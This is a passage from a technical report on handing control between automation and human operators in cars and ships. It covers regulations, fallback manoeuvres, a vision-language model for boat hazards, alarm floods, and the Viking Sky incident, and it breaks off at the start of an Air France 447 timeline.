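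At the January meeting, China's representative asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each series added uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. That does not answer the question, because adding uses is safe only if the existing uses are safe. The chair of the working party said the group would welcome safety data from every delegation, which suggests that delegates had little of it. Norway's representative also thought that the hands-off provisions might bring these cars too close to automated ones.

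The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, objects on similar grounds. Its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) argues that a driver whose eyes are on the road may still be thinking about something else. The introduction to Regulation 171 also states that driver monitoring cannot directly assess mental disengagement. With hands-off driving, the car can also no longer check for hands on the wheel, which leaves only the driver's gaze. Better gaze monitoring might detect a driver looking at a phone sooner than a hand sensor would, so the net effect could be either more distraction or less.

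### The next rules for automated cars

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's forum also adopted a regulation that covers automated driving more generally, including cars with no driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Governments have six months from 30 July 2026 to object (United Nations treaty notice, 2026), so the regulation cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. Under a proposed supplement, Regulation 157 would no longer apply to lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation.

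*The UN GTR for ADS*, from the software company AUTOCRYPT, describes a related set of global rules. If an automated function relies on a person to take over, the system must verify that the person is ready before it transfers control. If the person does not respond, the vehicle brings itself to a safe state. Verifying readiness is stricter in principle than detecting hands and eyes, but how strict it is in practice depends on how manufacturers measure readiness.

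China is making similar demands compulsory. 蔺 (2026), in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*, reports for the newspaper Beijing Business Today that the industry ministry published the national standard GB 44721-2026 on 4 August 2026 and plans to apply it from 1 July 2027. The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles at level 3, where the vehicle drives itself but needs a person to take over on request, and level 4, where it needs nobody within its operational design domain. It excludes automatic parking.

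The standard requires level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is able to take over. It also specifies when the fallback, which it calls a "minimum risk strategy", must start and how the car must carry it out. The automation has to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. Manufacturers have to tell buyers what the system cannot do and when their own role changes, and independent laboratories will test cars on tracks, on roads and in simulation. 蔺 gives no time limits, so it is unclear whether a Chinese driver will get more or less than ten seconds. Two level 3 models received conditional approval in China in 2025, and an academic whom 蔺 quotes expects large-scale use by 2027.

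### Calling someone else

On a ship with a crew, an unanswered alert can be escalated to another person. The bridge navigational watch alarm, specified in IMO's 2002 performance standard, resolution MSC.128(75), does this in case the officer on watch falls asleep or collapses. The officer has to reset a timer regularly with a single action, such as pressing a button. The owner or captain can set the timer to between 3 and 12 minutes. If nobody resets it, the alarm escalates as follows.

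| Time after the timer runs out | What happens | Total with a 3-minute timer | Total with a 12-minute timer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | A light flashes on the bridge | 3 min | 12 min |
| 15 s | An alarm sounds on the bridge | 3 min 15 s | 12 min 15 s |
| 30 s | An alarm sounds where the captain or a backup officer is | 3 min 30 s | 12 min 30 s |
| 2 min | An alarm sounds where other capable crew members are | 5 min | 14 min |

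On larger ships, the last interval may be as long as three minutes instead of 90 seconds, because the captain may need that long to reach the bridge. On cargo ships, the alarm may also alert everyone at once. The crew can reset the alarm only on the bridge, from places with a proper view outside.

The timer setting can determine whether the captain is ready in time. Suppose two 12-knot ships are approaching head-on and have 10 minutes left to start a turn. The officer on one of them resets the timer and immediately falls asleep. With a 3-minute timer, the captain hears the alarm after three and a half minutes. Captains surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues estimated that they would need an average of 2.9 minutes to arrive and understand an emergency, so a typical captain would be ready with more than three minutes to spare. With a 12-minute timer, the captain hears the alarm two and a half minutes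 after the deadline.

The watch alarm goes off when the officer does not press a button in time. It does not rely on traffic information, so it works even when the radar has missed another ship. But a drowsy officer can press the button out of habit, and if nobody comes, the alarm keeps sounding without steering or stopping the ship.

A remote operations centre could use the same escalation with much shorter intervals, since a colleague may be sitting at the next desk. The alert should go to one free colleague, because if it sounded at every desk, each operator might assume that another was dealing with it. The ship would also need its own fallback, because a fire or a network failure could prevent everyone in the centre from responding.

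### Why no fallback is safe everywhere

Stopping is often the natural fallback for a slow parcel van, but on a motorway it can create a new hazard. Suppose a car stops in its lane just beyond a bend, where drivers behind first see it from 150 metres. A driver approaching at 100 km/h who brakes at 4 m/s² needs 96 metres to stop, which leaves just under two seconds to react, and possibly less in rain or at night.

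Regulation 157 requires the car to stop wherever the risk is lowest given the traffic, the weather and whatever has failed, such as on the hard shoulder, in the slowest lane or in its own lane. Any car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during its fallback, because stopping in a fast lane is so dangerous. But changing lanes has risks too, especially if a sensor has failed. The regulation lets the car disrupt other traffic more in a fallback than in an ordinary lane change. Following traffic may have to brake at up to 3.7 m/s² instead of 3.0, and the gap when moving towards a slower lane or the shoulder may be half a second instead of one.

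A simple formula helps to compare the options. If m is the risk of carrying out the manoeuvre, h is the risk per minute afterwards and t is the time until someone resolves the situation, the total risk is roughly

R = m + h × t

Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that stopping in lane carries a risk of 1 unit plus 2 for each minute the car stands there, while changing to the shoulder carries a risk of 4 units plus 0.2 per minute. If the driver wakes up and drives on after one minute, stopping in lane is better, at 3 units against 4.2. If the car has to wait 20 minutes for help, the shoulder is better, at 8 units against 41. The two options are equal at 1 minute 40 seconds. The best fallback therefore depends on how soon a person will respond, and because the driver has already failed to respond, it would be wise to assume a long wait.

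Ships have a wider choice, but each option depends on equipment or surroundings that may be missing.

| Fallback | What it needs | Where it can be dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow down and keep the present course | Working steering and clear water ahead | Near land, or where low speed makes the ship hard to steer |
| Stop the engine and drift | Nothing | Near rocks or in a busy shipping lane |
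| Hold position | Suitable thrusters, power and a reliable position | In strong wind or current, or beside a fire |
| Anchor | Water shallow enough, a seabed that holds and room to swing | Above cables and pipelines, or in a narrow channel |
| Sail to a prepared waiting area | Engine, steering, navigation and collision avoidance | In heavy traffic along the way |

A ship that stops its engine loses speed through the water, and with it most of the rudder's effect. If it then drifts at 1.5 knots towards rocks half a mile away, it will reach them in 20 minutes. That may be long enough for an operator who responds within ten minutes and can restart the engine, but a tug an hour away would arrive too late. The same stop 20 miles offshore might leave half a day to respond. Protecting one part of the ship can also endanger the whole ship, as when the Viking Sky's engines shut down automatically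 near a lee shore.

The designers therefore need to choose fallbacks for each part of a voyage, and the automation has to keep checking that the current one is still possible. If the engine fails, the ship can no longer sail to a waiting area and may only be able to drift or anchor. The choice of fallback also changes how long the operator has to respond. Near the rocks, the best fallback may be a 15-minute passage back to open water, which the automation must start that much earlier than it would start to anchor. A ship should raise an alert before it enters water where it has no acceptable fallback, while it can still turn round.

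### Using a vision-language model to choose the manoeuvre

A predefined list of fallbacks cannot cover everything that might appear in front of a ship. Holding position is usually sensible in a harbour, but not next to a burning boat. The vision-language model in *Foundation models on the bridge* is meant to handle such cases until the operator takes over. The paper argues that stopping to wait for a person is not always possible at sea and can add to the danger.

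Their system keeps the model's freedom small. A fast monitor compares what the camera sees with the boat's earlier experience and raises an alert if a scene is unusual. The slower steps then follow:

1. Software marks which parts of a single camera image are water.
2. It generates short, straight paths ahead of the boat. It discards any that leave the water or come within 40 pixels of something else.
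3. It keeps up to 15 well-spaced paths and draws them on the image with numbers. Zero stands for holding position.
4. The model receives the numbered image and briefly describes what it sees, what that implies and what the boat should do. It then chooses one number.
5. The boat follows the chosen path at 1 knot or holds its position, until the operator takes over or the alert clears.

The model cannot send the boat across a quay, because none of the paths it can choose from crosses one. If the model takes too long, returns an unusable answer or has no safe paths to choose from, the boat holds its position and notifies the control centre. The model is also instructed to choose this fallback when unsure.

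The filter's forty-pixel margin covers a short distance near the boat and a much longer one far away, so it is smallest in the water the boat will reach first. The camera also cannot distinguish deep water from a reef just below the surface, so this system alone would not keep a ship off submerged rocks. The researchers expect a real product to add radar or other sensors that measure distance.

### Results in the harbour and at the controls

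The 40 test scenes came from a research boat in a sheltered harbour in Norway. Ten showed a flag that warns of divers, ten a person in the water, ten a fire and ten a sign such as "keep out". The flags and people in the water were real, but the researchers added the fires and signs with an image generator. They tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, running each model three times per scene.

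Models that answered in under 10 seconds understood the scenes almost as well as slower ones. A remote operator may need more than 20 seconds to take over, so a model that takes a minute might finish after the operator has already acted. Even in 10 seconds, a ship at 12 knots travels 62 metres. The boat in the tests started from rest, which avoided this problem. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

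In *Foundation models on the bridge*, the model outperformed simple rules, including keeping course and choosing the path with the most room. None of these rules can recognise a fire, so the comparison fairly tests whether understanding a scene helps. It is weaker evidence of how the model would compare with a ship's real collision-avoidance software, which predicts where other vessels will go. For the fire scenes, the researchers simulated the boat moving along the chosen path and measured its distance from the fire. The comparison with human judgements used the majority choice from three runs of the model, but the boat queries the model only once after an alert, so no other runs could outvote an odd answer.

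The sea trial ran all the parts together. An alert led to a manoeuvre, and a person in a control room ashore then took over with a joystick. The whole sequence worked, but one successful run in a harbour is little evidence of how often it would fail.

The way the joystick takes over deserves attention. The boat combines the two sets of commands as

command = (1 − α) × automation + (0.5 + 0.5α) × operator

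where α rises from 0 to 1 as the operator takes over. At first, the operator's input counts for half and the automation's counts in full. If the automation is pushing to starboard and the operator pushes equally hard to port, the boat still goes to starboard until α reaches one third. Only after that does the operator prevail. The researchers chose this to make the transition smooth and to let the automation resume if the radio link fails halfway through. It does give the operator some influence immediately, as IMO's Code demands, but for a moment both parties are steering. Rødseth and Wennersberg's rule that only one party is in control at a time would exclude this. At 1 knot the overlap is probably harmless. A faster boat would need a very short transition, or a button that sets α to 1 at once.

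Five operators also tried an interface for the handover. It shows the model's short descriptions of the hazard, its implications and the planned action, which roughly follow Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The study was formative, meant to improve the design. Five people are enough to reveal a confusing button or a badly placed message, but not to measure how reliably people take over. Even if all five had taken over successfully, the true failure rate could have been as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. The project also involved only one boat at a time, so it did not test whether the explanations help someone who has just turned away from another ship.

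Used this way, the model gives an operator who is on the way more time to take over. It helps much less if the operator never comes, because it chooses only once and the path it picks is short. At the end of the path, someone or something still has to decide what the ship does next, so a large ship near rocks needs a longer-lasting fallback ready.

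## False alarms, alarm floods and ignored alerts

Operators sometimes fail to respond to alerts because they no longer believe them. They may have good reason, since even an accurate detector gives mostly false alerts when real hazards are rare.

Suppose a ship meets a hazard in 1 hour out of 1,000. Its detector catches 99% of hazards but also sounds in 1% of safe hours. Over 100,000 hours, the detector catches 99 of 100 hazards and sounds in 999 of the 99,900 safe hours. Only 99 of its 1,098 alerts, about 9%, are real.

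In general, if hazards occur in a share p of all hours, and the detector sounds in a share h of hazardous hours and a share f of safe ones, the share of alerts that are real is

p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

Catching more hazards would hardly change the share of alerts that are real. If the detector caught all 100 hazards, it would still give 999 false alerts, and only about 9% of alerts would be real. To make half the alerts real, the designers would have to cut false alerts by 90%, to 0.1% of safe hours. With the original detector, a remote operations centre supervising six ships around the clock would hear about ten false alerts and one real one each week.

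Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but makes the detector miss more hazards. The table shows the same detector at four thresholds over 100,000 hours. It assumes normally distributed readings, with the same spread in safe and hazardous hours but a higher average in hazardous ones.

| Threshold | False alerts | Hazards missed | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 4,995 | 0.1 | 2% |
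| Original | 999 | 1 | 9% |
| High | 100 | 6 | 49% |
| Very high | 10 | 18 | 89% |

With graded alerts, designers can use two of these thresholds together. A reading above the original threshold raises a concern, and one above the high threshold raises an alarm. The operator then gets 194 alarms, about half of them real, and about 900 concerns. The detector still misses only one hazard completely. But only about 5 of the 900 concerns are real, so operators may stop looking at them. Using two thresholds works best for hazards that grow, because these become alarms even if nobody looked at the concern.

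The same detector would seem much better where hazards are common. If they occurred in 1 hour out of 20, 84% of its alerts would be real. Harbours have more hazards than the open sea, but they also cause more false alerts, because ships there routinely pass close to one another. Motz, Hockel and colleagues (2009), in *Development of a Concept for Bridge Alert Management*, recorded every alert on the bridges of six ships. About half concerned possible collisions or vessels that the radar had stopped tracking. On two ships, some of these alerts were about vessels in a harbour basin on the other side of land.

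### What false alerts and misses do to an operator

False alerts make each alert less informative, so an operator has less reason to respond quickly. If the system sometimes misses real problems, the operator can't rely on the absence of an alert and has to keep checking ships that haven't raised one.

Schliemann-Haug, whose study for Lloyd's Register included observers on ships' bridges, describes a night passage through the Strait of Gibraltar during which 163 alerts sounded in 2 hours 41 minutes. The officers mostly looked out of the windows while a quartermaster went round muting the alerts. They later estimated that there had been 50 to 70. On other ships, crews muted alerts without acknowledging them, because an acknowledged alert could sound again when the condition returned.

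The observers were pleased that the officers looked out of the windows, which was probably the best use of their time in clear weather. A remote operator has no window and must rely on cameras and the same equipment that produces the alerts.

A graded scheme can also fail because operators ignore alerts. One alert on the electronic chart, "crossing area", sounded so often that officers on several ships generally ignored it. Under IMO's rules it is a warning, one step below an alarm. But none of the officers Schliemann-Haug interviewed distinguished warnings from alarms, even after hearing about the official terms, and the crews treated all the alerts as annoying noise.

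These observations do not separate the effect of false alerts from the effect of the number of alerts, and nobody measured how much more slowly the officers responded. IEC 62061, the safety standard for industrial machinery, nevertheless gives alerts no credit for reducing risk. Schliemann-Haug's report explains that machine operators often ignore alerts and keep working.

A false alert can do harm even if no person responds to it, because automation may act on it. Maersk reported that a false oil-pressure alert shut down the main engine of the container ship Maersk Eindhoven in heavy seas. The ship could not manoeuvre for three to four minutes, and 260 containers went overboard.

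Misses matter more as operators supervise more ships and watch each one less. With the original threshold in the table, a centre with six ships would face a hazard without an alert about once every two years. With the very high threshold, this would happen every 40 days, and someone would have to watch the ships continuously.

Operators may not realise that they need to watch. Half an hour of faultless automated driving seems to have misled the drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' experiment. Missed alerts can therefore be especially dangerous when they are rare, because the operator has little experience of the system failing to warn them.

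### When one fault sets off hundreds of alerts

When a ship loses electrical power, its pumps stop, pressures fall, temperatures rise and instruments lose contact with each other. Sensors may report each of these effects separately, so one fault can produce a burst of alerts, which engineers call an alarm flood. Under the 2014 edition of the process-plant standard IEC 62682, a flood starts when more than 10 alerts sound in a ten-minute interval and ends when fewer than 5 sound in a later ten-minute interval.

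An alarm flood contributed to the explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. The control panel's graphics did not give operators the process overview they needed, and too many alerts made their response less effective. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. HSE also found that maintenance was inadequate and that nobody had assessed the possible consequences of a change to the plant.

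These problems made one another worse. Operators who saw the valve marked "open" had little reason to suspect it. They also lacked a good overview, which might have let them notice that material was going in and not coming out. They had to work this out from the alerts instead, and those were arriving too fast to be much help.

A flood can also hide a second fault. After a fire on the ferry Stena Scandica, the emergency generator ran but did not supply the emergency switchboard. The alert system reported this, but so many other alerts were sounding that the crew did not notice for about 45 minutes. An experienced officer eventually realised that the backup batteries were still discharging. By then it was too late to prevent a total loss of power, and helicopters evacuated passengers while the ship drifted for hours.

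An alarm flood can contain too many alerts for a crew to read in time, even if they read quickly. When the Viking Sky lost power, about 1,000 alerts sounded within ten seconds. At five seconds each, the crew would have needed about 83 minutes just to read them.

### How many alerts one person can handle

EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, estimates the share of an operator's time that alerts take up as

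W = R × T

where R is the average rate of alerts and T is the average time needed to deal with one. An operator who gets one alert a minute and spends 30 seconds on each has only half the time left for everything else. If W exceeds 1, unanswered alerts pile up.

IEC 62682, which draws on ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, sets limits based on this idea. Schliemann-Haug reproduces the 2014 edition's limits, which apply to one operator's console and require at least 30 days of data.

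| Average number of alerts | Very likely acceptable | Maximum manageable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per day | 144 | 288 |
| Per hour | 6 | 12 |
| Per 10 minutes | 1 | 2 |

The standard also says that no more than about 1% of ten-minute periods should contain over 10 alerts, and that a plant should spend no more than about 1% of its time in a flood. The ten most frequent alerts should together make up at most 5% of the total.

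Observers from Lloyd's Register counted alerts by hand on two passenger ships of the same design, both less than three years old. Their results are given here, converted to hourly averages.

| Voyage | Duration | Bridge alerts per hour | Engine control room alerts per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First ship, Minorca to Mallorca | 15 h 49 min | 22 | 46 |
| First ship, Strait of Gibraltar | 2 h 41 min | 61 | 41 |
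| Sister ship, La Palma to Tenerife | 15 h 42 min | 7 | Not available |

The first ship's engine control room received an average of 46 alerts an hour during the voyage, nearly four times the standard's limit of 12. Schliemann-Haug points out that the 111 alerts in the busiest hour were more than nine times the limit, but the average is the fairer comparison because the limit is for a long-term average. The standard was written for control rooms in process plants, and an officer steering a ship through traffic may be able to handle fewer than 12 alerts an hour.

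Average alert rates can hide short periods of overload. The captain of a very large cruise ship reported 2,748 navigation alerts in 14 days, or 196 a day, which is within the daily limit. During arrivals, however, an alert about leaving the planned route corridor sounded every 10 to 15 seconds on 12 unsynchronised displays, and the helmsman could not always hear orders. On a freight ferry more than 20 years old, the engine room was in an alarm flood only 0.42% of the time, well within the 1% target. Its engineers still faced 218 floods, the worst with 282 alerts in ten minutes. Schliemann-Haug suggests studying whether ships should be assessed separately for each kind of operation, such as manoeuvring and loading.

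A limit of 12 alerts an hour allows someone supervising six ships an average of two from each. The quieter of the two passenger ships produced seven an hour from the bridge alone, and if nobody were on board, the engine room's alerts would also go ashore. A cargo ship should have less equipment to report on. On one chemical tanker, observers heard only three alerts in the engine control room over eight hours that included a departure and an arrival. Low rates are possible, at least in some engine rooms, but a company could not assume that its present ships would have them.

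### Whether the bridge alert standard works

Schliemann-Haug compares two passenger ships that complied with IMO's bridge alert standard, MSC.302(87), with three that Motz and Baldauf studied in 2004, before the standard existed. The ships that complied had more alerts per hour on average in every type of waters. Schliemann-Haug concludes that the standard does not appear to achieve its goals.

| Waters | 2004 ships | First new ship | Its sister ship | Average of the two new ships |
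| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open sea | 3.2 | 14.7 | 4.3 | 9.5 |
| Coastal | 10.8 | 26.1 | 10.5 | 18.3 |
| Confined, such as harbours | 26.2 | 41.6 | 14.2 | 27.9 |

The increase comes almost entirely from the first ship. Its sister had slightly more alerts than the 2004 ships on the open sea, about as many near the coast and far fewer in confined waters. Both ships complied with the standard, but the first produced three times as many alerts as its sister. The first ship used the radar and chart settings that its company required, while the sister's captain had ordered more relaxed ones. The first ship also had a longer harbour entrance to pass through and perhaps more traffic. With only two ships, nobody can tell how much each difference mattered, and the comparison doesn't show that the standard made things worse.

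Maritime pilots, who board ships to guide them in and out of port, are unhappier still. IMPA's *Results of a Survey on Bridge Alert Management* (2026) contains 632 responses from members of the International Maritime Pilots' Association:

- 89% regarded more than 70% of alerts as unnecessary.
- 71% said that more than 70% of alerts repeated an earlier one about the same situation.
- 72% said that crews silenced more than 70% of alerts without doing anything else.
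- 76% blamed company policies for more than 70% of alerts.

The officers in the Lloyd's Register study were much more positive than the pilots. Of 65 officers on 15 ships, 54 said that most or all alerts were useful to them. Where they work probably explains part of the difference. Pilots are on board while a ship is in confined waters, when alerts are most frequent, whereas the officers included engineers and answered for the whole voyage. The surveys may also be biased in opposite directions. IMPA's respondents were 10% of the pilots it represents, and annoyed pilots may have been the most likely to answer. Schliemann-Haug worried that officers would tell a classification society what they thought it wanted to hear. Both surveys also rely on impressions, which may be unreliable, since the officers in the Strait of Gibraltar had noticed fewer than half the alerts.

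IMO is now debating engine rooms, which have no equivalent of the bridge standard. Norwegian investigators called for one after the Viking Sky incident. In January 2026, IMarEST (2026), the professional body for marine engineers, told an IMO sub-committee that copying the bridge standard would be "technically inappropriate". It argued that engineers often have to diagnose faults that spread between machines, and that the usual problems are needless alerts, alert floods and inadequate suppression rules. It recommended following IEC 62682 instead.

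According to IMPA (2026), the sub-committee rejected the current approach to bridge alerts and concluded that it needed a better one. IMPA had argued for this outcome and hopes to apply the new engine room standard to bridges later. Its position goes further than IMarEST's, which was only that the bridge standard is wrong for engine rooms.

The evidence supports a narrower criticism, that MSC.302(87) makes alerts more consistent but doesn't limit how many may sound. Limits for each kind of operation would address the pilots' complaints, and inspectors could check compliance from a ship's records.

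### Drivers who switch the warnings off

Car drivers can also silence warnings, and more thoroughly than a ship's crew can with a mute button. Since July 2024, new cars sold in the European Union have had to warn drivers about speeding, leaving the lane and tiredness. Delacroix (2026) writes in *Euro NCAP modifie sa notation pour limiter les alertes sonores* that some cars have as many as 15 different warning sounds and that most drivers turn the warnings off when they start the car, but gives no source for the claim about drivers. EU rules forbid cars from saving this choice, so drivers have to turn the warnings off again on every trip. Renault and Dacia have added a button that quickly restores a driver's preferred settings.

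Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, admits that it contributed to the problem. It used to reward manufacturers for including warnings without checking closely enough whether they were relevant. In November 2026, its director of strategic development, Matthew Avery, told Le Figaro that Euro NCAP's mission was to get rid of the beeps. The organization plans to take the frequency and relevance of warnings into account from 2029. *Trop de bips dans votre voiture neuve ?* (Baut, 2026) reports that cars that beep too much will be at a disadvantage.

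Avery compares switching off the warnings to disabling an airbag or a seat belt. The comparison is fair about the risk, but the warnings interrupt the driver several times on an ordinary trip, and an airbag does not. Turning the warnings back on for every journey keeps them on for drivers who don't bother to switch them off, but it may also make other drivers search through menus when they should be watching the road.

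Scoring cars on how often they beep lets a manufacturer improve its rating simply by raising thresholds. With the very high threshold in the earlier table, a car would hardly ever give a false warning, but it would miss 18% of hazards. Euro NCAP would need to count missed hazards as strictly as needless beeps.

### Reducing alerts without hiding real faults

The simplest remedy is to remove alerts that need no response. EEMUA 191 requires every alert to have a purpose, a defined response and enough time for the operator to carry it out. A signal that fails this test should not be an alert, but the system can still log it because an engineer might want the reading later. When Lloyd's Register asked officers to think of their ten most typical alerts, the officers said that 29% required action and 23% were "read and quickly forgotten". Removing only the forgotten ones would cut the load by about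 a quarter.

A few sources may cause much of the alert load. In Motz and colleagues' study, possible collisions and lost radar targets caused 51% of alerts, and most of those alerts came from the radio signals that ships broadcast to identify themselves. Changing the rules for these two kinds of alert could therefore reduce the load more than reviewing hundreds of rare ones.

Grouping helps when one fault has many effects. After a power failure, a single alert could replace separate ones for each stopped pump. But grouping can also hide an unexpected fault. On the Stena Scandica, the emergency switchboard was dead during an electrical emergency, and a rule that grouped all electrical alerts would have hidden this. A better rule would group only the effects that engineers expect from a power failure. The emergency switchboard should still have had power, so its alert would stay separate and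 be easier to see.

Grouped alerts can also give too little information. Engineers complained to Schliemann-Haug about "common" alerts, which showed that something was wrong with a machine but not what. To find out, they had to walk to a panel elsewhere on the ship, which nobody could do on a ship without a crew.

Suppression by context silences an alert when it has no meaning, such as a low-pressure alert from a pump that is switched off. Half the officers in the Lloyd's Register survey said they sometimes or often received alerts from equipment that was shut down. A system can also lower an alert's level instead of removing it. In the design that Motz and colleagues describe, losing one of three position sensors raises only a caution, because the remaining two still give a reliable position.

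When designers do not provide a good way to suppress needless alerts, crews improvise their own. Motz and colleagues expected officers to adjust their collision thresholds to the waters they were in, but on three of the six ships nobody changed them. Crews turned off the radar's sound instead, especially in port approaches. On one ferry, the crew kept the sound off on both radars throughout the voyage and set the collision limits to zero miles and zero minutes, which removed the needless alerts but also any warning of a real collision.

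An adaptive system would make such adjustments itself. Baldauf proposed collision thresholds that depend on whether ships are meeting, crossing or overtaking, on the sea area and on visibility. Motz and colleagues report significantly fewer warnings in preliminary tests on recorded open-sea traffic. They give no figure, and ships already had the fewest alerts on the open sea. To support the approach, the tests would also have to show that the warnings removed were all needless.

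Cars are also beginning to adapt to the driver. Zurvas (2026), in *New ANCAP Rules Target Nagging Beeps, Buttons and Door Handles*, writes that Australia's car safety ratings now reward driver monitoring that stays quiet when the driver is watching the road. This is sensible for a reminder to look at the road, but silencing a takeover request for the same reason would be a mistake, because a driver can watch the road and still be waiting for the car to act.

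Before relying on suppression, a company could run it in the background and have engineers check every alert it would have hidden. If they checked 3,000 unrelated alerts and found no real fault among them, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 was real. But one of the passenger ships had about 2,500 machinery alerts a day. If the system suppressed 2,000 of them and 1 in 1,000 was real, it would hide two real faults every day. To be equally confident that it would hide no more than one a year, the engineers would have to check about 2.2 million alerts, which would take three years.

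Suppressing so many alerts is therefore hard to justify by testing alone. Repairing faulty sensors and correcting bad thresholds prevents needless alerts. Suppression can then be limited to the fewer cases that engineers can explain, with a list of suppressed alerts on the operator's screen and a rule that restores each one when the reason for suppressing it ends.

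## Accidents in which the handover failed

Ships, aircraft and newer cars record much of what their automation detected, which alerts it gave and what the operator did. After an accident, investigators can often use these records to reconstruct a failed handover to the second. In some accidents the alert came too late to help, while in others people noticed it in time but did not believe or understand it.

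### Viking Sky and the oil alerts

On 23 March 2019 the cruise ship Viking Sky lost all propulsion in a storm off Hustadvika, an exposed stretch of the Norwegian coast, with 1,374 people on board. Four diesel generators normally powered the ship, but generator 3 was out of service with a broken turbocharger. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky, Hustadvika, Norway* (2024) describes the sequence of events.

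| Time | What the automation did | What the crew did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 March, 01:11 | Raised a low oil level alert for generator 2 | Acknowledged it after two seconds |
| 23 March, 05:02 to 09:04 | Raised four low oil level alerts for generator 4 | Acknowledged them and added no oil |
| 13:37 | Raised a low oil pressure alert for generator 4 and moved some of its load to the others | Acknowledged it and did nothing more |
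| 13:40 | Raised a very low oil level alert for generator 1 | Acknowledged it; it cleared within eight seconds |
| 13:45 | Shut down generators 4 and 2 | Called the chief engineer, who arrived about six minutes later |
| 13:56 | Kept generator 1 running | Restarted generator 2 |
| 13:58 | Shut down generators 1 and 2, which left the ship without propulsion or steering | Sent a Mayday and dropped both anchors, which did not hold |
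| About 14:12 | Kept blocking restarts because of low oil pressure | Began pumping oil into the tanks |
| 14:22 | Allowed a restart | Got generator 2 running under manual control |
| 14:37 | | Had both propulsion motors working |

By 14:37 the ship was within its own length, 228 metres, of running aground. At its average drift of about 4 knots, it would have covered that distance in less than two minutes.

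These figures correct an earlier account by Porathe, who had only a 2019 interim report and counted 18 low-level alerts that morning and four generators shutting down. The final report lists four alerts that morning and three running generators.

The crew had a reason to ignore the alerts. The sensors that triggered them often disagreed with measurements made by hand, and the alerts sounded frequently in bad weather. On the morning of the accident, the sensor in generator 4's tank showed 1.9 cubic metres of oil, while an engineer's measuring tape showed 3.0. The crew trusted the tape, and NSIA agrees that it was more accurate. But nobody had told them how much oil the tank needed, so they couldn't judge whether 3.0 was enough. The oil was too low, even though the sensors exaggerated the shortage. As the ship rolled, the oil moved away from the suction pipe, which drew in air. A simulation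 suggests that the accident would probably not have happened if the tanks had been filled to the engine maker's highest recommended level.

The alert system also made the pattern hard to see. Each low-level alert disappeared from the screen when the reading recovered, usually within a minute. Engineers on the two morning watches received about 200 alerts, only four of them about generator 4's oil level. An alert for an open refrigerator door had the same priority as one for an engine shutdown. Linington (2024), in *Viking Sky near-grounding report*, adds that alerts did not differ in sound or colour, and that near-constant alerts had left the crew less sensitive to them. A system that counted repeats could have raised the alert level when the same tank triggered its third or fourth alert in a morning.

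The handover therefore failed because the operators did not understand what the alerts required, which neither the system nor the company had told them. The alerts had reached the right people, who acknowledged them within seconds.

After the first two generators stopped, the ship slowed to below 6 knots, and the automation responded by retracting the stabilisers, the fins that reduce rolling. This increased the rolling that was exposing the suction pipes. The crew put the stabilisers back out by hand at 13:56, about two minutes before the blackout.

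When the engines on Viking Sky stopped, control returned to the crew without a takeover request. The engineers had practised blackouts, but never one without a standby generator. To restart an engine remotely, they had to reset the alert at the engine and again in the control room, and several attempts failed because they did this in the wrong order. NSIA's *Report on loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024) describes the delay in starting to fill the tanks as difficult to understand, and recommends that ships record sound in the engine control room. The company now drills this kind of blackout at least twice a year and has added a screen that shows only blackout alerts.

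The shipyard rejects NSIA's conclusion that the oil tanks broke international design rules, and the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident* endorses only part of the report, but neither objection changes the sequence of alerts.

### Would a veto have saved the engines?

Porathe argues that the automation should have let the crew keep the engines running, even at the risk of damage, because the ship was in danger and sheltered water was only half an hour away. This argument can be tested against the final report.

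The first difficulty is time. The engine protection waited four seconds after oil pressure became critically low, to avoid reacting to brief fluctuations, and then stopped the engine. The alerts giving the cause appeared about eight seconds after the shutdown, among some 50 others. An engineer would have had four seconds to decide whether to veto the shutdown, without having seen those alerts. A better display could have shown the cause at once, but four seconds is still too short to weigh losing an engine against losing the ship. The crew would have needed to set the veto in advance, for example before entering Hustadvika.

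A veto could also have made things worse. According to the engine maker, even brief exposure of the suction pipe to air can severely damage an engine. The shutdown left generator 2 able to restart, and the ship escaped because it did. If the crew had kept all the engines running without enough oil, the engines might all have been too damaged to restart.

Porathe's argument is still partly convincing. The pipes were only exposed for moments at a time, so the oil pressure might have recovered between rolls. Saving 1,374 lives would also justify losing an engine. A reasonable compromise would be to let the crew override the protection on one engine and keep the others protected, but it is uncertain whether that engine would have lasted half an hour.

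Adding oil earlier would have been much safer than either choice. The ship's transfer pump could move 10 cubic metres an hour, so it moved at most 1.7 cubic metres between 14:12 and 14:22. That was enough to get generator 2 running, although the engine shut down again that evening and needed more oil. If the crew had started pumping at the 13:37 pressure alert, they could have added up to 3.5 cubic metres before the blackout. If they had started at 05:02, they would have needed little more than an hour to add all 10.8 cubic metres that they eventually used. Porathe is right that the automation should have involved the crew in the decision. It would have been most useful to do so hours before the shutdown, with an alert to add oil.

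### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. It crashed less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation bureau, BEA, published its final report in 2012.

| Time (UTC) | What the automation did | What the crew did |
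| --- | --- | --- |
| 2:10:05 | Disconnected the autopilot, and then the automatic thrust control | One co-pilot said that he had the controls, and pulled the nose up |
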